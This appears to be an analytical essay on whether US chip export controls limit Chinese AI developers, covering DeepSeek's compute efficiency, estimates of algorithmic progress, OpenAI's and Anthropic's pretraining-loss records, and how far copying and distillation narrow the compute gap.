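Critics of export controls read DeepSeek's success as proof that chips are not the binding constraint. Though limited to second-rate chips, DeepSeek had produced a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in DeepSeek's own tests. Its R1 model came close to matching OpenAI's o1 four months after o1 was first released, scoring lower on six of the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek gave both scores. R1 was also cheaper to use, at $2.20 per million tokens of output, compared with $60 for o1.

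The price gap is poor evidence of efficiency, since Epoch AI attributes most of it to OpenAI's profit margin. R1's low training cost doesn't show that it needed less compute than o1 either, because OpenAI has not published o1's training compute, and Epoch compared the two models only on scores and prices. V3 can be compared with Meta's Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took 11 times as many operations as V3's, yet V3's base version beat it in DeepSeek's tests. That is a large gain, but Meta was not the most efficient American developer. Epoch's best guess was that DeepSeek trailed the leading American laboratories in software efficiency by about six months.

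Defenders of controls, including Amodei, reply that costs were falling anyway, by his estimate fourfold per year. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and outsiders estimate that training it took about 2 × 10^25 operations. On Amodei's trend, an equally good model should have needed about 1.8 × 10^24 operations twenty-one months later. V3 took nearly twice that but was probably better than the original GPT-4 in most ways, so it is close to the trend. DeepSeek could also learn from what others had already tried, which, as Second Thoughts points out, is easier than going first. Still, DeepSeek followed the trend despite the controls, which had evidently not kept it from finding or adopting good ideas. This complicates the case for denying it chips. The trend does support Amodei's claim that a leader can use the same ideas on more chips.

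The defenders' best evidence is the chips DeepSeek used. Nvidia could sell the H800 to China until October 2023, and High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 A100s before the first controls. DeepSeek therefore trained V3 on hardware that the rules had slowed in one respect, and it worked around that limit. It did not have to use the H20, whose arithmetic speed the later rules cut. V3 shows that the 2022 controls failed to stop a model of this size, but it is weak evidence about the effects of a real shortage of computing power.

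DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but that the ban on advanced chips was. He may have wanted sympathy or support from Beijing, but he said it before V3 made DeepSeek famous, and it fits the effort his engineers put into saving chip time. A laboratory with chips to spare has less reason to rewrite low-level communication code. The effects of a shortage would be in the experiments and larger models that DeepSeek never attempted, which readers can't see from a report on a finished model.

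### Efficiency and scale since 2025

Chinese developers have since made their methods more efficient and their largest models much bigger. The table applies the rule of thumb to four models released after V3. These estimates don't include the additional compute used for reinforcement learning.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
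| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | not public | 1 to 2 × 10^25 |

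DeepSeek's fourth generation includes one model pretrained with less compute than V3 and one pretrained with more. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the base version of the small Flash model beats that of V3.2, an updated V3, on most of the company's benchmarks, although its pretraining took a quarter fewer operations than V3's. The larger Pro model's pretraining took three times as many as V3's. Both models need much less compute and memory than V3.2 on long texts because they merge the stored keys and values of neighbouring tokens into one entry. Some layers merge a few tokens at a time and use only the most relevant entries, while others merge many tokens and use every entry. With a million tokens of text, Pro needs 27% of V3.2's operations per token and a tenth of its memory for keys and values.

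DeepSeek remained behind the frontier despite these gains. The company estimated that Pro was three to six months behind in reasoning. Shen (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V4 Pro来了，但IPO前还有两场硬仗* that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put it about eight months behind overall. The centre also found that Pro's low price per token does not always make it cheap to use, because a model can need more tokens or attempts to complete a task. Depending on the test, Pro cost from 53% less to 41% more per task than the rival model it was compared with.

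DeepSeek's newer releases continue the Flash line. V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, beats the much larger Kimi K3 on several benchmarks, including tests of programming and computer security, according to company figures in China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026). But V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as V4-Flash. An update released on 17 October was still the newest model on DeepSeek's list of releases in mid-November. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) reports the company's claim that the update finishes tasks faster and with shorter outputs, which would reduce inference compute.

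Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is the clearest case of growth. It runs 16 of its 896 experts for each token. Moonshot says on its Kimi website that better design, training and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability, but concedes that K3 still trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* says K3 has 104 billion active parameters and notes that Moonshot hasn't published how many tokens or which chips it used for training. If K3 trained on as many tokens as K2, its pretraining took more than three times as many operations as K2's. If it trained on as many as V4-Pro, it took about seven times as many. Either way, physical compute increased by more than efficiency did.

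A company with a moderate stock of chips could do a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations. At the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s, 10,000 of them would take a little over two months. Wallstreetcn infers that Moonshot has thousands of chips of the H100's generation but no large installation of Nvidia's newer systems. Those older chips would be enough if the run lasted somewhat longer.

Z.ai, another Beijing developer, makes the boldest claim for a smaller model. In November 2026 it announced GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, and said it was as intelligent as models with two to three trillion. Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, points out that the announcement contained no benchmark scores for the model. Even if the claim is true, the design saves memory rather than compute. GLM-5.4 sends each token through a block of its layers twice, with the same parameters, so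 the second pass takes as many operations as separate layers would. The memory savings are valuable in China because export controls also cover high-bandwidth memory.

Chinese developers still have far less compute than their American rivals. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and describes efficiency as the way such companies make up for part of the gap. Efficiency has not stopped them from seeking more compute. When DeepSeek released the final version of V4-Pro in August 2026, it was raising money and expanding its computing capacity, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026).

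## How fast algorithms improve, and who gains most

DeepSeek's savings are part of a longer trend, and the export debate often confuses two measures of it. The *catch-up rate* is how fast the compute needed for an existing capability falls. The *frontier contribution* is how much algorithmic progress has improved the best models, apart from the extra compute those models used. If the catch-up rate is tenfold a year, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's chips can do next year what the leader does now, but it may not be able to do what the leader will be doing by then.

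### Efficiency in units of compute

Researchers express efficiency as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old training method needs 10^23 operations to reach a certain loss or benchmark score and a new one needs 10^22, the gain is tenfold. Researchers can estimate this gain by training models with and without a technique, which isolates its effect but is affordable only far below the frontier. A regression on released models can include large ones, but compute and methods improved over the same years, so their effects are hard to separate.

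AI companies can measure algorithmic progress better because they know how their own methods scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses at how they do it, using made-up numbers. In the example, a company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its scaling curve for the 2025 methods shows that matching the newer model with those methods would have taken 10^26 operations. The efficiency gain is therefore 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or a little over threefold. Davidson suspects that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside the companies rest on calculations like this.

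### The falling cost of an old capability

In the best-known study, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated from hundreds of language models that pretraining became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times as efficient each year. This may be too high. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) cite an argument that the models with the most compute also tended to look the most efficient, and that correcting for this could cut the estimate about tenfold.

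For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, September 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author ran an experiment instead. They paired the publicly known model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each of those years. They then trained small models on these pairings with up to 10^19 operations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better models cut it 3.7-fold. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they cut it about 44-fold in six years, which means efficiency slightly less than doubled each year.

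The largest statistical study is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026). It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fits the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(C) + period + developer + residual

Here y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and C is its training compute, estimated with the rule of thumb for pretraining. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the left-hand side, so any other change that adds d has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(d/0.79). Being released in the last period rather than the first had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5. A typical model from late 2024 therefore needed 7.5 times less compute than one from early 2023 to get the same score, which is an improvement of about 3.5 times a year.

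Differences between developers were larger than this shared progress. By the regression's estimate, Microsoft used compute about 61 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times. Mertens and colleagues call this developer-specific advantage the "secret sauce", which includes good data and the use of stronger models as teachers. Models from the same developer also varied widely. After adjusting for release period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th.

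Catch-up rates in the same data are much higher if one follows only the record holders. The smallest model from a major developer to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after a correction for guessing, needed 50 times less compute by the end of the period than at the start. With small developers included, the reduction was about 8,000-fold. In December 2025, the researcher Aaron Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached each level of capability with the least compute, and estimated a catch-up rate of 16- to 60-fold a year.

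| Estimate | What it follows | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 paper | Pretraining methods, 2012–2023 | 22,000× | 2.5× |
| Patel and Han | Public designs and data in small models, 2019–2025 | 44× | 1.9× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Typical model, early 2023 to late 2024 | 7.5× | 3.5× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Smallest model from a major developer, about two years | 50× | 7× |
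| Mertens and colleagues | Smallest model from any developer, about two years | 8,000× | 90× |
| Scher | Most efficient models, 2023–2025 | – | 16× to 60× |

Much of the spread comes from following records rather than typical models. A record can only improve, and it improves as more developers try, even if nobody learns anything. If efficiency varies as widely as it does among models from the same developer, and follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the best of 100 models would need about a quarter of the compute of the best of ten. A small model may also hold a record because its developer trained it on a stronger model's answers or on material close to the test. That is useful to the developer, but the compute figure leaves out the compute used for the stronger model.

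The estimates also cover different stages of training. Ho's 2024 paper and Patel and Han's experiment deal only with pretraining, while benchmark scores of released models include the effects of later training. A low target score also makes progress look faster. Small models can be tuned to score above 15% on a multiple-choice test, but nobody has shown that the compute needed for frontier mathematics or programming falls 90-fold a year.

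By the earlier formula, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute and no new chips would reach the leader's present level in 22 months if algorithmic efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year, in ten months at 16-fold and in seven at 60-fold. The higher rates are probably too optimistic for a general-purpose model, because no single developer holds every record.

### What algorithms add at the frontier

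*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, fitted capability scores to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Although the method uses neither dates nor compute, the leading models' scores rose in a nearly straight line over time. Each year they gained about as much as GPT-5 gained over GPT-4.5. The paper's estimates of gains in algorithmic efficiency are higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

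Mertens and colleagues used their regression to estimate what drove improvements in model performance. They compared the best model in the first period of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in the last, GPT-4.5. Training compute rose almost 5,000-fold between the two, while shared algorithms contributed a 7.5-fold gain. Compute accounted for 77% of the earlier model's performance and 88% of the later one's. On a separate test of difficult mathematics, the gain from shared algorithms was 11-fold and compute's share was about 73%. The researchers conclude that no firm or country is likely to keep a lead without superior access to compute.

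The 5,000-fold figure overstates how much frontier compute grew because it starts from Llama 2 70B. That model was trained on two trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10^23 operations. GPT-4, a much stronger model from the same period, probably took about 24 times as many. Measured from GPT-4, compute would have grown about 200-fold. On a log scale, it would then account for 72% of the combined gain from compute and shared algorithms, instead of 81%. OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4 or GPT-4.5, so both estimates are rough.

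The regression also assumes that a better method is equivalent to multiplying compute by the same factor at every scale. If some methods help more in large training runs than in small ones, the regression will attribute part of their benefit to compute.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues could not find enough inventions to explain the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and removed or replaced its improvements since 2017 one at a time. Most gave less than a twofold gain. They also counted the gain from switching to the Transformer from the older long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, whereas a Transformer can access every earlier token directly. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM,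 but the improvement from combining them was only 7.9-fold.

The researchers found the missing gains when they trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. But the improvements made since 2017 gave about the same gain at every size tested.

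Another gain that grows with scale came from a better balance between parameters and training text. An influential 2020 recipe put most additional compute into larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the amount of text should grow as fast as the model. The two recipes give similar results in small runs, but the difference grows with the size of the run.

The study's estimates, extrapolated to 2023, account for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. Switching to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributes a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. If the study is right, much of the seemingly steady progress in algorithms came from two inventions that became more valuable as developers bought more chips.

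Suppose a method's gain doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, and compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as it did for notable models. Measured efficiency then rises by about 50% a year without any new ideas. This rapid progress appears when each new model is compared with an LSTM, but not when it is compared with an early Transformer, which shows no progress.

These experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than frontier models, so the extrapolation is long. The study took its twofold estimate for mixtures of experts from earlier papers and left out better data and tokenizers, citing the uncertainty of the estimates. Patel and Han's 12-fold gain from data suggests that this omission matters.

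Gains that grow with scale distort comparisons over short periods less than over long ones. In Davidson's example, the company could train a model with the 2026 methods but only the 10^25 operations it used in 2025. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold instead of 3.3-fold. Over a decade in which compute grows a millionfold, the two measures can differ by far more.

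### Who gains from the same idea

As Amodei argues, a leader can use the same ideas on more chips, so an improvement that helps both laboratories equally leaves the gap in effective compute as it was. To narrow the gap, it has to help the poorer laboratory more:

new gap = old gap × (leader's gain / follower's gain)

The Transformer did the opposite and widened the gap between poor and rich laboratories. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiment, switching from the LSTM to the Transformer was equivalent to having 7.9 times as much compute at the easier loss target and 29 times as much at the harder one. If a poor laboratory can reach only the easier target and a rich one can reach the harder, the switch widens the gap between them by a factor of 3.7, measured in LSTM compute. If the gain from an algorithm doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, a tenfold gap in compute becomes a twentyfold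 gap in effective compute.

Once both laboratories use Transformers, the leader's extra chips give it a larger advantage in capability, because loss falls faster with compute than it did before. This doesn't mean that the follower must wait longer, since a follower with a tenth of the chips still needs ten times as many to match the leader.

Patel and Han suggest that other model research has worked in a similar way. As runs grow, training becomes unstable, memory fills up and communication between chips slows training down. Much of the research removed these obstacles, so its main benefit was to make more compute usable. A laboratory that can't afford a run of that size gains little from knowing how to keep it stable.

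Better data may favour the follower. Careful filtering helps a small model a lot because it has little capacity to waste, while a large model can absorb much more mediocre text. Strict filtering can hurt a large model, because it leaves too little text and forces the developer to repeat it. This is a plausible explanation of Patel and Han's result, but they tested only small models, so their result doesn't show what happens at the frontier. The evidence from released models is also weak. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, developers of larger models appeared to use compute less efficiently, but the difference was not statistically significant.

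An improvement can help followers more than the leader for reasons unrelated to scale. DeepSeek's workaround for slow links between chips was most useful to companies that had to use the slower chips. If the leader already uses a method secretly, publishing it helps only those who lacked it. And if leading developers ran short of useful text, they would gain less from additional chips, although Patel and Han say they have no active reason to expect this. Critics who cite falling costs need to show that one of these conditions applies.

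### The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

Until November 2026, outsiders had to infer the leading laboratories' progress in pretraining mostly from finished products. Then OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed them as a basis for common safety limits. The measure, log-perplexity, is another name for pretraining loss. OpenAI calculated it for 13 models on the same code, which it had kept out of training.

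*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. With loss measured in natural logarithms, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 raises the typical probability the model assigns to the correct token from 40% to 47%.

Most of that drop is recent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the speed-up between fourfold and tenfold, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Under a scaling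 law, steady growth in effective compute should have produced smaller and smaller drops instead.

Translating the drop into effective compute requires guessing how much of the loss no training can remove. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, a hundredfold increase in compute halves the rest. If the unavoidable loss on OpenAI's code is 0.4, reaching a loss of 0.76 takes about ten times GPT-4's effective compute, and if it is 0.6, about 80 times. The law was also fitted to general text, and code may follow a different curve. The record therefore shows a clear change of pace, but that change can't be converted into a number of chips.

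Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's figures may not correct for its change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress before 2026 and make the later acceleration look sharper. OpenAI also concedes that the test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact, though he does not rule it out.

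Anthropic answered with its own curve on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies used different test data, so the curves don't show which has the better base model.

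Loss also doesn't reflect much of recent progress, because it doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Over that period, nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from training after pretraining and from models that reason before answering.

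This may help explain how Chinese developers kept up. While the leader's base models hardly improved, a follower could come close with a moderate pretraining run and then compete on reinforcement learning. Models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese, show a similar pattern. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, at a constant pretraining loss, the capability of open reasoning models rises 52% as fast as the best open models improve overall, with a margin from 35% to 75%. But reinforcement learning also needs chips, so compute use can grow even when pretraining loss stays constant.

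If pretraining has become a major source of gains again, large stocks of chips should matter more. But neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index yet shows a break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that the balance between this skill and the quality of the base model has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

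### What sped up OpenAI's pretraining

Larger runs and better methods both lower the loss, so a loss curve can't show which one caused an improvement. If OpenAI mainly trained on many more chips, the acceleration is direct evidence that compute matters, and a rival without the chips can't reproduce it. If OpenAI mainly found better algorithms, a rival could benefit as soon as it learned of them, provided they also work in smaller runs. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could follow the 2026 gains as soon as 2027.

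AI help with the research may also have lowered the loss in 2026. If so, progress would now depend partly on the best existing models and the inference compute to run them, and a leader would have both. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that such help explains a recent speedup in Anthropic's benchmark gains. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when AI agents were still too weak to help much, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Both speedups could have come from each company's first use of large-scale reinforcement learning. This weakens the case that AI help caused the speedups, but it concerns benchmark scores and leaves open what lowered the loss in 2026.

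The most specific explanation is that OpenAI had a backlog of pretraining improvements. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), it was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a base model from about March 2026, as two years of research bearing fruit at once. In gw's reconstruction, the company repaired its pretraining, applied the backlog of improvements, and then scaled up quickly on chips it had acquired in the meantime. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months after Spud, which leaves enough time for a very large training run of three to four months. gw relies on public remarks and outside estimates, and presents this account as the hypothesis to beat, not as established.

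The backlog fits the evidence best. It accounts for OpenAI's long flat stretch and sudden drop, and for the weaker break at Anthropic, whose loss had kept falling. General causes such as AI assistance should have affected both companies. They may well have contributed, since Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but they don't explain why OpenAI's record changed so much more.

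If this is right, it would be a mistake to project the sevenfold rate far into the future, because a company can clear a backlog only once. It would also mean that compute was not the binding constraint on OpenAI's pretraining in 2024 and 2025. The company was adding chips, but its base models barely improved until its researchers solved the problems that kept it from using those chips. The spare chips then let it scale up within months. A Chinese laboratory that solved the same problems would benefit from better methods but would have no comparable reserve of chips to run them on.

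## How far copying and distillation make up for fewer chips

A developer that is behind can save compute by reproducing methods that the leader has published or hinted at, which lets it skip many of the failed experiments that led to them. It can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of the leader's model. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study of pretraining efficiency, analyzed these shortcuts for Epoch AI in April 2026. He concluded that for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute, they probably narrow the gap several-fold but don't close it.

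### Reproducing a method

One of Ho's examples is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind demonstrated it in late 2020 but held back the details. A small group of academics knew the outline of the design but not the exact architecture or training methods. Within seven months they built their own program, RoseTTAFold, and they published it on the same day as DeepMind's full description. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and by Ho's rough estimate it took half the compute.

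Reasoning models spread about as fast. Several developers followed OpenAI's o1 within months. Epoch estimates that R1, including its base model V3, took 4 × 10^24 operations to train. It guesses that o1 took ten times as many, assuming that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and added little compute afterwards. Some of the difference would also come from V3's efficient design rather than from copying. Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. If this hearsay is true, a rich rival copied faster than any poor one, and that kind of copying doesn't narrow the gap between rich and poor developers.

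Copying a method reduces the compute needed for research but not for the final training run. If experiments take two-thirds of a leader's development compute, a follower that skipped all of them would still need a third as much compute as the leader. Actual followers skip far fewer, as the research spending of MiniMax and Z.ai shows. Epoch AI checked whether followers devote a larger share to final training than leaders do. MiniMax's figures were consistent with this, but Z.ai's were not. A follower also needs perhaps three months for a new run, even if it knows the method perfectly.

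### Distillation step by step

In the original, technical sense of distillation, a student model learns the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. If the teacher assigns 60% to one word and 30% to another, the student learns both numbers, not just the word the teacher generated. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to their models don't reveal enough information for this. The export debate is about a looser kind of distillation, in which the student trains on text that the teacher generated.

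Distillation starts with prompts, about a million of them for a large data set. Good prompts are often the hardest part, Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. A teacher model then answers the prompts. Its reasoning is more useful for training than its final answers, but OpenAI and Google hide most of it, so developers look for ways to draw it out. They then discard bad answers and train the student model to predict the remaining text token by token, as in pretraining. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning.

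A teacher model helps much less in the next stage, reinforcement learning, because the student has to learn from its own attempts and needs compute to generate them.

Reuters found an early example of distillation in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. Data sets have since become much larger. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, from Lambert's course on post-training, puts a well-known public set from 2023 at about ten million tokens and one from 2025 at about ten billion.

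Even so, supervised fine-tuning is cheap. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or roughly four billion tokens, to pass R1's skills on to smaller models. For a student with 32 billion parameters, one pass through this text takes

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 operations.

The distillation step would take about 630 chip-hours at the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s, compared with 2.66 million for pretraining V3. A chip shortage therefore hardly affects this step, but it does affect the student's pretraining beforehand and the reinforcement learning afterwards.

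### How much of the teacher survives

The table gives Ho's figures for R1 and for four Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. MATH, like AIME, is a set of competition mathematics problems. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
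| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7B student keeps 95% of its teacher's score on MATH but only about 70% on the other two tests. The smallest student scores not far above chance on GPQA. Ho calculates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. He distrusts the larger figure because a developer can tune a small model for a particular test, so he looks for cases where a model performed well across many tests.

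Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its recipe, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. The saving in compute was probably smaller still, because some of the work moved from training Olmo 3 to running other models. Lambert writes that the Olmo team used millions of GPU-hours to generate synthetic data, which is on the scale of DeepSeek-V3's entire training, though on different chips.

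When a Chinese company buys answers from Claude or GPT to train its own model, the computation that generates those answers runs on American chips. Lambert calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute" for this reason, and adds that getting into a banned service is far easier than smuggling and installing tens of thousands of GPUs.

Ho's other evidence is OpenAI's "mini" models. Their speed suggests they may have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge. Ho calls the evidence patchy because one case shows a saving in tokens and another in parameters. He also can't rule out that a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could let a lab with fewer chips catch up. The "several-fold" estimate is best treated as an informed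 guess.

Copying and distillation would still matter a great deal. If compute grows tenfold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is 12 months behind. Making the follower's compute go three times as far would cut that lag to about six months, and making it go five times as far would cut the lag to less than four. Measured lags are similar. Chinese models are seven months behind on average, and Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been four months behind since January 2026. A smaller gap in compute would produce the same lags without any distillation, so the match only suggests that distillation is helping.

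### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models (Taipei Times, 2026). The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* reports that OpenAI had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees use third-party services to hide their origin. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

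Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of an even larger campaign that lasted six weeks. Alibaba did not immediately reply either, according to Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). The token counts below use Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for all four companies.

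| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 290 to 720 billion |

In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named these four companies, along with StepFun and Z.ai, in a joint advisory. The agencies described distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They said DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure leaves out the cost of distilled data. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, and a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

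Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses and account data that it has not released, and both it and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. The agencies' advisory supports the accusations, though it may rest partly on Anthropic's and OpenAI's records. It seems likely that large-scale distillation took place, but it is much less clear how much it helped.

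Lambert considers the amount of data DeepSeek allegedly collected negligible for a new model. He thinks the 150 to 400 billion tokens that MiniMax and Moonshot together may have collected could meaningfully improve a model, since Olmo 3 used about 20 billion for supervised fine-tuning. But he doubts that distillation is crucial to Chinese models and expects it to matter less as reinforcement learning grows. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, agrees that distilled data mostly gives the student model a start and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning. Both have worked on models trained with distilled data. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told the agency that it was one factor among several.

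The White House overstated copying in at least one case. In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and called it competitive with Anthropic's Fable 5, the White House accused the company of copying Fable (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). But Anthropic had released Fable 5 only about five weeks before K3, and disabled it worldwide for part of that time because of new US restrictions. Lambert concludes that training on Fable 5's outputs probably had no effect on K3. Outputs from earlier Claude models could have affected it.

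China's Ministry of Commerce makes a similar point about timing in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. It rejects the accusations, cites the short intervals between American and Chinese releases, and counters that many American companies distil Chinese models. At least one American company, Thinking Machines, used outputs from Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. But distillation still favours the follower overall, because a follower gains more from a stronger model than a leader does from a weaker one.

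### Leading and following with few chips

Critics of chip controls can cite distillation as evidence that China has found a way around them. Anthropic argues that distillation "reinforces the rationale" for controls, because Chinese progress depends on American models and extracting their capabilities at scale takes advanced chips. The dependence is plausible, though Anthropic hasn't shown how large it is. The claim about chips is weak for the extraction itself, which runs on the provider's chips. Even training a model of V3's size on 400 billion tokens of answers would take less than 3% of V3's pretraining compute. The claim is stronger for reinforcement learning, because the follower needs its own chips for that.

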